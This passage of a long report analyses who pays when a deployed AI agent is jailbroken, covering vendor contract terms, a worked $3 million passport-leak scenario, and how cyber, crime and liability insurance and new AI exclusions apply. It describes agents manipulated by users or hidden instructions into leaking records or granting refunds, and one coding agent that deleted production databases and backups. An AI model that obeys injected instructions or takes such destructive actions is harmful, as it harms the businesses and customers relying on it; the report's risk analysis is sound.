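| Provider | Claims it covers | Effect of disabling or bypassing safeguards | Cap on what it owes | What the customer takes on |
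|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | IP claims over authorised use and outputs | No specific filter condition, but use must comply with the terms | 12 months' fees, with no cap on indemnities | Claims over inputs and policy breaches, without a cap |
| OpenAI | IP claims over services and outputs | Output cover ends if the customer or its users disable, ignore or fail to use safety features | 12 months' fees, with no cap on indemnities | Claims over its application, its content and breaches of the agreement (May 2025 terms) |
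| Google Cloud | IP claims over training data and unmodified outputs | Output cover ends if the customer disables or circumvents filters | A limit in its general terms | Claims over its data, its applications and policy breaches |
| AWS | IP claims over outputs of listed services | Cover ends if the customer interferes with filters or fails to enable them | No cap on this indemnity | Responsibility for its own and its users' inputs and outputs |

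These indemnities deal with copyright and other IP claims, but most of the travel company's jailbreak losses would be of other kinds. None of the indemnities would cover a forbidden refund, a leaked passport or a stranger's loss to fraud.

Newer clauses about AI agents put further responsibility on the customer. OpenAI makes users responsible for supervising its agents and for any purchases the agents make. AWS makes customers of a preview service that lets agents make payments solely responsible for the transactions and any disputes. In October 2026, Google extended the indemnity it receives from customers to breaches involving AI agents. These clauses don't deal separately with agents hijacked by an attacker. OpenAI's clause refers to actions taken "on your behalf", so a customer could argue that a hijacked agent was acting for the attacker. OpenAI could reply that the customer chose what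 access to give the agent and agreed to supervise it.

### What large buyers ask for

A large buyer can try to change these terms, but there is little public evidence on how often it succeeds. State of AI, an online wiki, reports March 2025 figures from TermScout, a contract-analysis company, and CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. The two organisations found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an IP indemnity. Only 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation. These figures cover what contracts contain, not how many buyers asked for better terms and failed to get them.

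VendorBenchmark's *Enterprise AI Contract Terms Benchmark* gives $1 million or more in committed spending as the typical threshold for an IP indemnity from a major provider. That can't be a general rule, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms offer one to ordinary business customers. But if customers usually have to spend that much to win concessions, the travel company, which spends $200,000 a year, is unlikely to get much beyond the standard terms.

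Software buyers often ask for a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches. Whether it helps after a jailbreak depends on how the contract defines a breach. If the definition requires someone to break into the developer's systems, the passport leak doesn't count, because the attacker never entered them. The travel company's own agent, which had permission to read the records, disclosed them. To benefit from a higher cap of, for example, ten times its fees, the buyer would need a definition that includes a model disclosing data because of a jailbreak or hidden instructions.

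In a security warranty, a developer can promise a result, such as an attack success rate of no more than 1% in an agreed test, or an action, such as fixing any reported jailbreak within seven days. Because attackers invent new methods, the developer may find it easier to promise prompt fixes than a low attack success rate.

Buyers may also want notice when a model changes. The US government is a large enough buyer that it could write its own clause on this. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave ordinary customers less. OpenAI had to notify them of an update that materially reduced the service's functionality, and they then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that made the model easier to jailbreak but left it otherwise just as useful might not have counted as such a reduction.

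Audit rights have a similar gap. In 2025, OpenAI's customers could request an independent audit report once a year on its security policies, procedures and controls. The report could show that OpenAI protected its computers well without showing how often users jailbroke its models. A buyer worried about jailbreaks would do better to ask for attack success rates and permission to run its own tests on each new version.

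### A $3 million jailbreak

Suppose the travel company decided not to restrict the agent's access to passport details, and a user jailbreaks the agent into handing over thousands of guests' records. The company spends $700,000 investigating the leak and notifying guests, and $1.8 million settling their claims. It also loses $500,000 in profits from cancelled bookings, which brings its total loss to $3 million.

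Under terms like Anthropic's, the company bears all of this unless it can prove that the developer broke the contract or a legal duty, that the breach caused the leak, and that the losses it claims are direct. The developer never promised that the model would resist jailbreaks, so the company may be unable to prove a breach. The contract excludes the lost profits, and the two sides could dispute whether the guests' settlements are direct losses. Even if the company won every argument, it would recover only $200,000 and bear the other $2.8 million.

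The guests might also sue the developer. If that suit cost the developer $600,000 in legal fees and damages, the travel company would owe this too under its indemnity, for a total of $3.6 million. Its insurer might refuse to pay the $600,000, because some policies exclude liability that a company has assumed by contract.

Suppose the company had negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, or $1 million. If nothing else in the contract changed, the company would probably still recover nothing. A higher cap raises the maximum the developer can owe, but the company must still prove that the developer is liable. It therefore also needs a warranty that a jailbreak could breach.

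Suppose first that the developer had warranted that no more than 1% of attacks in an agreed test would succeed. One successful jailbreak wouldn't prove a breach, because the warranty allows some attacks to succeed. If the company ran 300 independent attacks, it would expect three to succeed at the promised rate. Even at that rate, six or more would succeed about 8% of the time, so the company would need at least seven successes to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate was above 1%. It would also have to test the version that was running when the leak occurred, which the developer may have since replaced.

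Proving that the breach caused the leak could be even harder. Suppose the true success rate was 2%, twice what the developer had promised, and the attacker made 100 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success was 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 86.7%. At the promised rate it would have been 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63.4%. The breach therefore added only 23.3 of the 86.7 percentage points, so it accounts for roughly 27% of such leaks. An arbitrator who asked whether the leak would probably have happened anyway would have to answer yes, and the company could lose even after proving that attacks succeeded twice as often as promised.

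The company would have an easier case if the developer had promised to fix reported jailbreaks within seven days. Suppose someone had reported this jailbreak a month before the leak and the developer had done nothing. The dates would prove the breach, and the company could use the agent's logs to show that the attacker had used the reported method. The company would then need to prove at least $1 million of direct losses. It could do so if the arbitrator accepted the $700,000 for investigation and notices and part of the settlements. The developer would pay $1 million and the company would bear the other $2 million.

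| Contract | What the company must prove | Developer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | A breach of contract or legal duty that caused direct losses | $0 without proof, at most $200,000 with it | $2.8 million to $3 million |
| Cap of five times fees, no new warranty | The same | Probably $0, at most $1 million | $2 million to $3 million |
| Cap of five times fees, with a promise to fix reported jailbreaks | A missed deadline, use of the reported jailbreak, and at least $1 million of direct losses | $1 million | $2 million |

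These figures leave out legal costs and the guests' claims against the developer. If the contract kept an exclusion like K.3, the developer's breach would also release the company from its indemnity to the extent that those claims arose from the breach. The company could then save up to the further $600,000. With the full saving, its total cost would fall from $3.6 million under the standard terms to $2 million, so the warranty and higher cap together could be worth $1.6 million after this incident.

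### Who should bear the loss

Developers have good reasons to resist open-ended liability. They can't see or control everything their customers build, partly because customers want privacy. AWS, for instance, describes Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access". Google promises not to store prompts longer than it needs to answer them unless the customer agrees, though it may log some when it suspects abuse. The travel company decided what its agent could read, and it could have restricted access to passport details for $10,000 a year. The developer also earns the same 20 cents from a conversation whether the agent is quoting opening hours or handling passport details.

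Liability would also raise prices. If one customer in 200 suffered a $3 million loss each year, full compensation would cost an average of $15,000 per customer, or 7.5% of what the travel company pays. Legal costs and a reserve for bad years would add to that. A developer that couldn't tell risky customers from safe ones would have to charge both the same, so a shop whose agent only gave opening hours would help pay for the travel company's leak. The travel company would also have less reason to restrict its agent if it expected the developer to cover the whole loss.

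The main reply is that only the developer can change the model. The travel company can limit what an attacker gains and add filters, but it can't retrain the model to resist the next attack. When the developer fixes a weakness, all its customers benefit. Under the standard terms, the developer has a financial reason to make the fix only if robustness helps it win or keep customers, or protects it from claims that the customers' indemnities don't cover.

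Uncapped liability is commercially possible, since providers already accept it for some IP claims, including ones that depend partly on how customers use the model. Smith and Nowbar of Microsoft wrote that if the use of Copilots created legal issues, "we should make this our problem rather than our customers' problem". Copyright is an easier risk for developers to accept than jailbreaks, because much of it depends on training data they chose. Microsoft also wanted to reassure customers worried about copyright claims. Still, its promise shows that a provider can accept a risk it doesn't fully control if it sets conditions on the customer's safeguards.

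A contract could do something similar for jailbreaks by making each side responsible for what it controls. The developer would pay, up to a substantial cap, when it failed to fix a jailbreak it knew about. The customer would bear losses from giving the agent unnecessary permissions or switching off filters. Many incidents would involve both failures, as the passport leak did, and the parties would still have to argue about how to split the loss. But they would be arguing about dates, permissions and settings, which are easier to prove than a model's true attack success rate.

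Such a warranty could also help with the lemons problem. Suppose a developer that fixes jailbreaks quickly expects to pay out $1 million a year for every 1,000 customers, while a slower rival expects to pay the same amount for every 50. The warranty would cost the quick developer $1,000 per customer a year and its rival $20,000. The quick developer could offer it at a price the rival couldn't match, and buyers could take the offer as evidence of better maintenance. Few vendors seem to compete this way, since only 17% of the contracts in the TermScout and CodeX figures included even a promise that the product would comply with its documentation.

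## What ordinary insurance policies cover and exclude

The travel company's contract with its developer leaves it with most of the cost of the passport leak, so it turns to its insurers. The leak cost the company $700,000 for investigation and notices, $1.8 million for guests' claims and $500,000 in lost profits, and the company may owe the developer another $600,000 under its indemnity. The company bought its policies before it had thought about jailbreaks, and each covers a different kind of event. To collect, it must show that the jailbreak counts as one of those events, and the insurer may still refuse to pay under an exclusion.

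| Policy | What usually triggers it | Jailbreak losses it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security failure or a breach of personal data | Investigation, notices and guests' claims over a leak |
| Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) | A customer's claim that a technology service failed | Guests' claims over a leak |
| Crime | Theft or fraud that takes money directly | Forbidden refunds |
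| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | Claims over dangerous or defamatory output |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | A claim that the directors ran the company badly or misled investors | Shareholders' claims after a leak |

### Cyber insurance and "unauthorized access"

According to Carrier Management (2026), most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a specific security event, such as unauthorized access to a computer system. In the passport leak, a user only typed messages into the company's public chat window, and the agent disclosed records it was allowed to read.

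An attacker can trick a public-facing AI into revealing protected data without intruding on any system, so a policy that requires unauthorized access may not pay. Jeremy King, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, describes this problem in Lowenstein Sandler's *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes*. He calls such attacks prompt injections, as insurers often do even when the user types the messages directly. Leung and colleagues also give the unauthorized access requirement as an example of wording that insurers and policyholders could dispute.

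The insurer could argue that all the access was authorised, because the company allowed the user to send messages and the agent to read the records. The company could reply that it allowed the user to ask about one booking, not about thousands of other guests. An attacker who types database commands into a website's search box also uses an input meant for the public, and most people would call that hacking. The insurer might answer that those commands make a computer run the attacker's code, while the agent only read messages and responded to them, as the company intended.

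The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access under the main federal hacking law when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. This helps the travel company, because other guests' records were off limits to the user. But the court was interpreting a criminal statute, and an insurance policy has its own definitions. The company has a good argument if its policy covers access beyond what it authorised, and a weaker one if the policy requires an intrusion.

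A company may not need to show that a jailbreak was a security incident to claim on its cyber policy. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains that a breach of personal data can also trigger such a policy. If the policy covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, such as passport numbers, it may not matter how the attacker obtained it. The company would still have trouble claiming for a jailbreak that exposes no personal data, such as one that gets the attacker a refund.

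Some insurers have changed their wording to avoid the dispute. Coalition, a cyber insurer, changed its definition of a "Security Failure" to include AI-specific events after hearing customers' worries about prompt injection. In one of its examples, an attacker tricks a hospital's chatbot into disclosing patients' records, and the hospital has to pay for forensic work, lawyers and notices. The insurer QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Many older cyber policies don't mention AI, according to Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage*.

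A jailbreak is easier to claim for under a cyber policy than an agent's own mistake, because a jailbreak involves an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that such an event may not trigger a cyber policy, since there was no intruder. The travel company should therefore keep its agent's logs, because without them it may be unable to prove that a user manipulated the agent.

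Even a policy that explicitly covers AI losses may pay little, because some insurers set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim. Suppose the travel company has $5 million of cover, with a retention of $50,000. The policy covers lost income only while the company's systems are down, and they stayed up. It also excludes debts owed only because of a contract, so it does not cover the $600,000.

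| How the cyber policy applies | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| The leak triggers full cover | $2.45 million | $1.15 million |
| The leak triggers cover with a $500,000 AI sublimit | $500,000 | $3.1 million |
| The leak does not trigger cover | $0 | $3.6 million |

The company's share of the loss from the same attack therefore varies by almost $2.5 million, depending on a definition and a sublimit in its policy.

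### Tech E&O, crime, general liability and D&O

Tech E&O insurance mainly protects companies that sell technology. It leaves most businesses that use other companies' AI tools without cover, according to a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reported in the industry newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. The travel company could argue that its booking site is a technology service, but its insurer might argue that the company sells holidays. If the company qualifies, the policy could pay for the guests' claims. It wouldn't normally pay the company's investigation costs, and strangers who lost money to fake airline notices may not count as customers.

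Ropes & Gray adds that tech E&O policies are generally written for decisions made by humans, so they may not clearly cover a system acting alone. The firm also cites a case in which a tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented and a customer had relied on. A traveller who jailbroke an agent into offering a discount would have a much weaker claim, and the company might have no liability to insure.

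Crime insurance seems to fit forbidden refunds better, since someone has obtained money by deception. Many policies cover fraudulent instructions, but insurers wrote that wording with deceived employees in mind. The traveller deceived a model, and didn't necessarily impersonate anyone. Leung and colleagues note a dispute over whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies. Ropes & Gray warns that crime and cyber policies may both fail to cover a fraud that uses fake video, such as the $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, in which fraudsters impersonated its chief financial officer.

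The refunds may also be too small to insure. The company expects to lose $6,000 a year to them, far less than a $50,000 retention. If someone used a reliable jailbreak to obtain 1,000 refunds of $300, the loss would be $300,000. The insurer would pay $250,000 after the retention if it treated the refunds as one loss, but nothing if it treated them as 1,000 separate losses.

Commercial general liability insurance covers a business against claims for bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and for personal and advertising injury (Coverage B). Most of the travel company's jailbreak losses are purely financial, so they don't fit Coverage A. Coverage B typically includes claims over publishing material that violates someone's privacy, and the guests might argue that the leak was such a publication. But the agent disclosed the records to one attacker, and courts have disagreed about how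 widely information must spread to count as published. Many policies also have a data-breach exclusion. A jailbreak that made the agent defame a hotel, or tell a guest that an unsafe swimming spot was safe, would fit general liability much better.

D&O insurance covers claims against a company's managers, and sometimes against the company itself. The insurer Chubb lists poor oversight, misleading disclosures and regulatory investigations as ways an AI incident could lead to such claims. The leak alone wouldn't trigger the policy. But if the directors had told investors that the agent could not reveal passport details, shareholders might sue when it did.

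How claimants describe an incident can decide which policy applies. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, explains that insurers usually look at the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology behind it. A single leak might produce a privacy claim under the cyber policy, a claim for bad service under tech E&O and a shareholder suit under D&O. With three insurers involved, each may argue that another should pay.

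### Contractual promises and deliberate acts

Liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract, except for liability it would have had anyway. The travel company may owe its guests $1.8 million under privacy or negligence law even without a contract, so the exclusion shouldn't affect that sum. It owes the developer $600,000 only because of the indemnity in the developer's terms, so an insurer can refuse to pay that part even if it covers the rest.

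The exclusion makes sense for the insurer, which based its premium on the company's ordinary legal liability. If a company could pass the cost of its contractual promises to its insurer, it might agree to almost any terms. The travel company had little choice about the developer's terms, but it could ask the insurer to name that indemnity in the policy for an extra premium.

Insurers also exclude losses that a policyholder causes on purpose. An outsider's jailbreak is deliberate, but the company didn't intend it, so the exclusion normally wouldn't apply. The company would have a weaker claim if its managers knew that a jailbreak was exposing passports but told customers that the agent was safe. Leung and colleagues point out that private liability insurance has never covered intentional misrepresentation, so D&O exclusions for knowingly false statements about AI mostly restate an old rule.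 The insurer could also have reason to contest the claim if the company gave a false answer about its safeguards when it applied for insurance.

### Silent cover

When a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, any cover it provides is called silent cover. Ropes & Gray notes that a business may discover only after a loss that its insurer disputes the cover, or may wrongly assume it has none and never make a claim. The insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. If one policyholder in 200 had a $2.45 million claim like the travel company's each year, the insurer would need $12,250 a year from every policyholder to cover these claims, and its premium may include none of that.

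Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks, which exposed them to large losses under policies they had priced for fires and storms. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disabled computers at companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered a wide range of physical and business losses. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled soon afterwards.

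Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, responded with bulletins requiring property insurers to state whether they covered cyber losses. Leung and colleagues see the same split in AI, with some insurers adding cover and others adding exclusions. They consider silent AI cover the harder problem, because AI can be the cause of a loss, a tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or part of the background. AI is central to the loss if the travel company's agent leaks a passport number, but it hardly matters if a thief uses a chatbot to write a polite email and then steals a laptop.

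Businesses also have fewer alternatives than they did when insurers removed cyber risks from general liability policies, because separate cyber insurance was already available then. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer yet sells a product that fills the gap left by the AI exclusions. Specialist policies exist outside the admitted market.

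### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions for generative AI available as endorsements, which are documents that insurers attach to a policy to change its terms. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes the exclusions.

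| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video and code. The travel company's agent meets this definition. The definition doesn't distinguish between a company's own AI and a tool it buys, so the company can't avoid the exclusion by pointing out that someone else trained the model.

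W. R. Berkley, an insurance group, wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* reports that Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. That could include a spam filter or a system that scores payments for fraud, even if it generates no text.

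The exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI and, according to Insurance Journal, its failure to identify AI-generated content from someone else. Read literally, "any person" includes the attacker. If an attacker used a chatbot to draft messages that persuaded a travel company's employee to release passport records, the insurer could try to apply the exclusion even though the company used no AI.

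None of the three ISO forms changes a cyber policy, so a company could have CG 40 47 on its general liability policy and still have full cyber cover for a jailbreak. According to an August 2026 Carrier Management report that drew on analysts and eight executives at major companies, cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, including for cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, or where one model's failure affects many organisations.

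Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have begun adding AI exclusions and sublimits to cyber policies, as well as to professional indemnity and D&O. Fenwick still considers cyber the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and expects coverage to narrow more in tech E&O and D&O. For a company worried about jailbreaks, a change to the definition of "security failure" in its cyber policy probably matters more than the general liability exclusion CG 40 47, because general liability would have covered few of its likely losses even without that exclusion.

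### Filed exclusions and policies in force

US insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before they use it in standard policies. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them were already in force. These figures don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, because an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can add 40 records without attaching it to any customer's policy.

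*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 filing records, although its headline refers to policies. According to the article, five large insurers (AIG, Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers) had filed by April to use either the ISO exclusions or similar wording of their own. In November, *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026) reported that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions, but that some had not implemented them.

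Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, the co-founder of Testudo, a startup that sells AI liability insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. The available figures don't confirm his prediction, and his company benefits if buyers believe it.

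Insurers have reasons to file policy wording they don't plan to use yet. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might attach only for customers it considers risky. Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. They could still add them at a customer's next renewal, which might leave the customer little time to find other cover.

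Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, looked at more than 40,000 forms from the first months of 2026. Big “I” reports that it found about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of another policy. A buyer that checks only its main policy would miss these exclusions. For example, if a company has $1 million of general liability cover and a $5 million umbrella policy above it, and only the umbrella policy excludes AI, the company is covered for just the first $1 million of a $3 million AI-related injury claim.

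Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusion filings. Insuraviews found that they had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably pending or had some other status, so the final approval rate could be much higher. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording and poor definitions of generative AI.

Counts of filings can also understate the change. Fenwick warns that insurers may reduce AI cover without a labelled AI exclusion, by revising the basic policy, narrowing a definition or adding a question to the application.

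### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map all these positions. They listed 55 AI threats, including prompt injection, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or endorsements, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently read the public evidence and chose one of four codes. "Affirmative" meant that the insurer's public materials named the threat or clearly included it, "excluded" meant that they removed it from cover, and "silent" meant that cover would depend on disputed wording. The fourth code was for combinations with no public position.

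The coders found a position in 461 cells. They coded 243 (52.7%) as affirmative, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. They resolved disagreements by discussion and usually chose the more cautious code when still unsure.

Leung and colleagues call their result an upper bound on the affirmative cover that can be observed, because their coders counted a threat as affirmatively covered if an insurer's product page named it, even if they hadn't seen the policy. An insurer might advertise cover for data leaks on its product page but set a low sublimit or require an intrusion in the policy itself. The researchers also had no data on claims paid, so their result doesn't show that insurers would pay about half of AI claims.

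The percentages also depend on which products the study includes, because each cell counts equally whether the insurer has ten customers or 10,000. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 affirmative cells, or 56%. The three ISO forms share one column. The coders marked three threats as excluded in that column, counting only those that the published wording directly captures, compared with 39 for Berkley's absolute exclusion. If a court read the ISO wording broadly enough to exclude 39 threats too, and the extra 36 previously had no position, the excluded share would rise to 25.6% and the affirmative share would fall to 48.9%.

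Leung and colleagues considered whether prompt injection claims might move from cyber insurance to specialist AI policies, some of which describe an attack as a failure of the model's performance. They think it more likely that cyber insurance will remain the main cover, with AI policies filling gaps. Cyber insurers have covered new kinds of attack before, including ransomware, and stolen data is a familiar loss even when the thief used a language model.

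They also found no product that clearly covered or excluded the risk from a single agent that can access private data, read untrusted text and send information out. The travel company's agent can do all three, so an instruction hidden in a hotel's message can expose a passport. They suggest that insurers examine this combination before offering cover, and that companies remove one of the three elements if they can.

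### The case for and against broad exclusions

Insurers have little claims history to use in pricing AI losses. A model's behaviour is also hard to predict, and one error can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices. Lam argues that exclusions give underwriters enough stability to accept a customer they might otherwise turn away. On this view, a company is better off with a general liability policy that excludes AI than with no policy. The exclusion also keeps customers who hardly use AI from paying for those who rely on it heavily.

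Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, worry about exclusions that remove cover for much more than the uncertain risk. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle also said that there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often part of an existing risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has a commercial interest in selling policies that clients find useful, just as Lam's employer has an interest in selling exclusions.

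Jailbreaks are hard to price, which justifies some limit on coverage but not the exclusion of every loss in which AI played a minor part. If a visitor to the travel company's office slips on a wet floor, the insurer can price that accident from decades of claims, even if an AI tool scheduled the cleaner. An insurer could limit its exposure to jailbreaks with a sublimit, or exclude only losses that an AI output directly caused. Either would leave coverage for familiar risks unchanged.

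Competition may push insurers away from aggressive exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that such exclusions could make policies less attractive now that most businesses use AI. Insuraviews expects that some exclusions will be blanket and others will preserve cover for AI use that a company has disclosed and can audit.

### Disputes over "arising out of"

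Most of the AI exclusions depend on the words "arising out of". Insurers can argue that these words require only some causal connection, so AI needn't be the main cause. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Even if the project's staff checked and approved the drawing, the insurer might say that the resulting injury arose out of generative AI. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate could face the same argument.

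Policyholders can contest an exclusion on several grounds. Policyholder Pulse explains that US courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording against the insurer. Courts have sometimes upheld cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, and they may refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it removes nearly all the cover the customer paid for. This last argument grows stronger as companies use AI in more of their work, because an exclusion for any connection with AI could eventually apply to almost every claim.

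The first dispute may be over defence costs. Under many US liability policies, the insurer must defend the whole lawsuit if any claim in it might be covered. Suppose a hotel sues the travel company because a user jailbroke the company's AI agent into calling the hotel a fraud, and because an employee repeated the accusation in a newsletter without using AI. The insurer could exclude the first claim under CG 40 47, but might still have to pay the company's lawyers to defend both because the second may be covered.

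According to McMullin, no court had issued a leading decision on the new AI exclusions by July 2026. McMullin expects the first major disputes to concern D&O and errors and omissions policies. In December, Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) still described the coverage fights as yet to come. Insurers and policyholders therefore have to rely on older cases about other exclusions, and those cases don't settle how much a model must contribute to a loss for an AI exclusion to apply.

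The new AI exclusions could help some policyholders with claims over earlier injuries. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happened while the policy was in force, even if the claim comes years later. A company facing a claim over a 2023 injury could argue that its insurer wouldn't have needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if the 2023 policy had already excluded AI. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, but an insurer can reply that it added the exclusion only to clarify an existing limit.

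## Insurance written for AI failures

A company whose ordinary policies exclude AI losses, or leave their coverage unclear, can buy affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against them. The products differ mainly in what triggers a payout. Some pay when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, others when a third party makes a claim over something the AI did, and others when an attack on an AI tool counts as a security failure. A jailbreak could meet any or none of these conditions. Insurers rarely publish the policies, so a buyer without a quote has to judge most of these products from press releases, product pages and interviews.

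### Performance guarantees

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured AI performance since 2018, now under the name aiSure. In one version, an AI provider guarantees that its model will meet a measured target, and Munich Re pays the customer's losses if the model misses it. Another version covers a company's own losses from AI it has built or bought. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these products don't require legal liability, so a company could collect without being sued.

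Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, sells aiSure cover with limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, says a policy might set a target for a property valuation model to come within 10% of the final sale price, or for a fraud detector to identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before writing a target into the policy, the insurer compares the model's past predictions with actual outcomes to see whether the target is realistic. It then monitors the same kind of data.

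Suppose a fraud detector is meant to catch 98% of fraudulent payments but catches only 97% of 10,000, which average $200 each. It misses 300 payments instead of 200, and a guarantee that covers the shortfall pays for the extra 100, or $20,000.

Jailbreaks fit this design poorly. The product pays for a missed accuracy target "rather than after a cyberattack", as The Royal Gazette puts it, and none of Bertram's examples concerns resistance to attack. In principle, the travel company's vendor could guarantee that the agent would refuse 98% of attempts to get a forbidden refund. These refunds are frequent, small losses, which Munich Re considers its product suited to. But a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, whereas the travel company would have to search its logs for failed jailbreaks to calculate the refusal rate. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's rate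 may be a poor basis for this year's target.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Armilla, a Toronto company, sells AI liability insurance as a Lloyd's coverholder, so it writes policies on behalf of insurers that bear the losses. These insurers include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex, according to Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*. When Armilla launched the policy in April 2025, it described the trigger for coverage as underperformance, such as an AI system's failure "to perform as intended" (Armilla, 2025).

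*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished, describes a narrower trigger. The insurer would pay out over a mistake only if it judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, for example by giving correct information 85% of the time after starting at 95%.

The article applies this trigger to Air Canada. A customer travelling to his grandmother's funeral asked the airline's chatbot whether he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot told him that he could apply up to 90 days later, as American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* recounts. The airline refused to pay because its rules required him to apply before buying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer, found that it had not taken reasonable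 care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

Armilla said that its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The tribunal's decision concerned only one conversation, so someone would have had to grade a sample of the chatbot's answers to find out whether it had. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 85%, because it would contain about five errors in the first case and about 15 in the second. But if the chatbot had given the same wrong answer about bereavement fares since its launch, and the insurer's initial measurement had included such errors, its performance would not have declined and the airline would have received nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy would have paid without knowing the chatbot's overall error rate.

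### A jailbreak that works at the expected rate

The travel company's red team succeeded in 2% of its attempts to get a forbidden refund. Suppose an insurer accepts 2% as the expected rate and sells the company a policy that covers the company's own losses only if the agent's failure rate exceeds 2%.

| Attempts in a year | Success rate | Refunds at $300 each | Loss | Worse than expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
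| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $6,000 | No |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $60,000 | No |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $15,000 | Yes |

In the first case the company collects nothing, which is reasonable because the insurer would have to charge more than $6,000 to cover a loss that it expects every year. The company does better to treat these refunds as a running cost. In the second case, ten times as many travellers try the trick and the company loses $60,000, but it still collects nothing because the agent is no easier to fool than before. The company can collect in the third case, although its loss is only a quarter as large as in the second.

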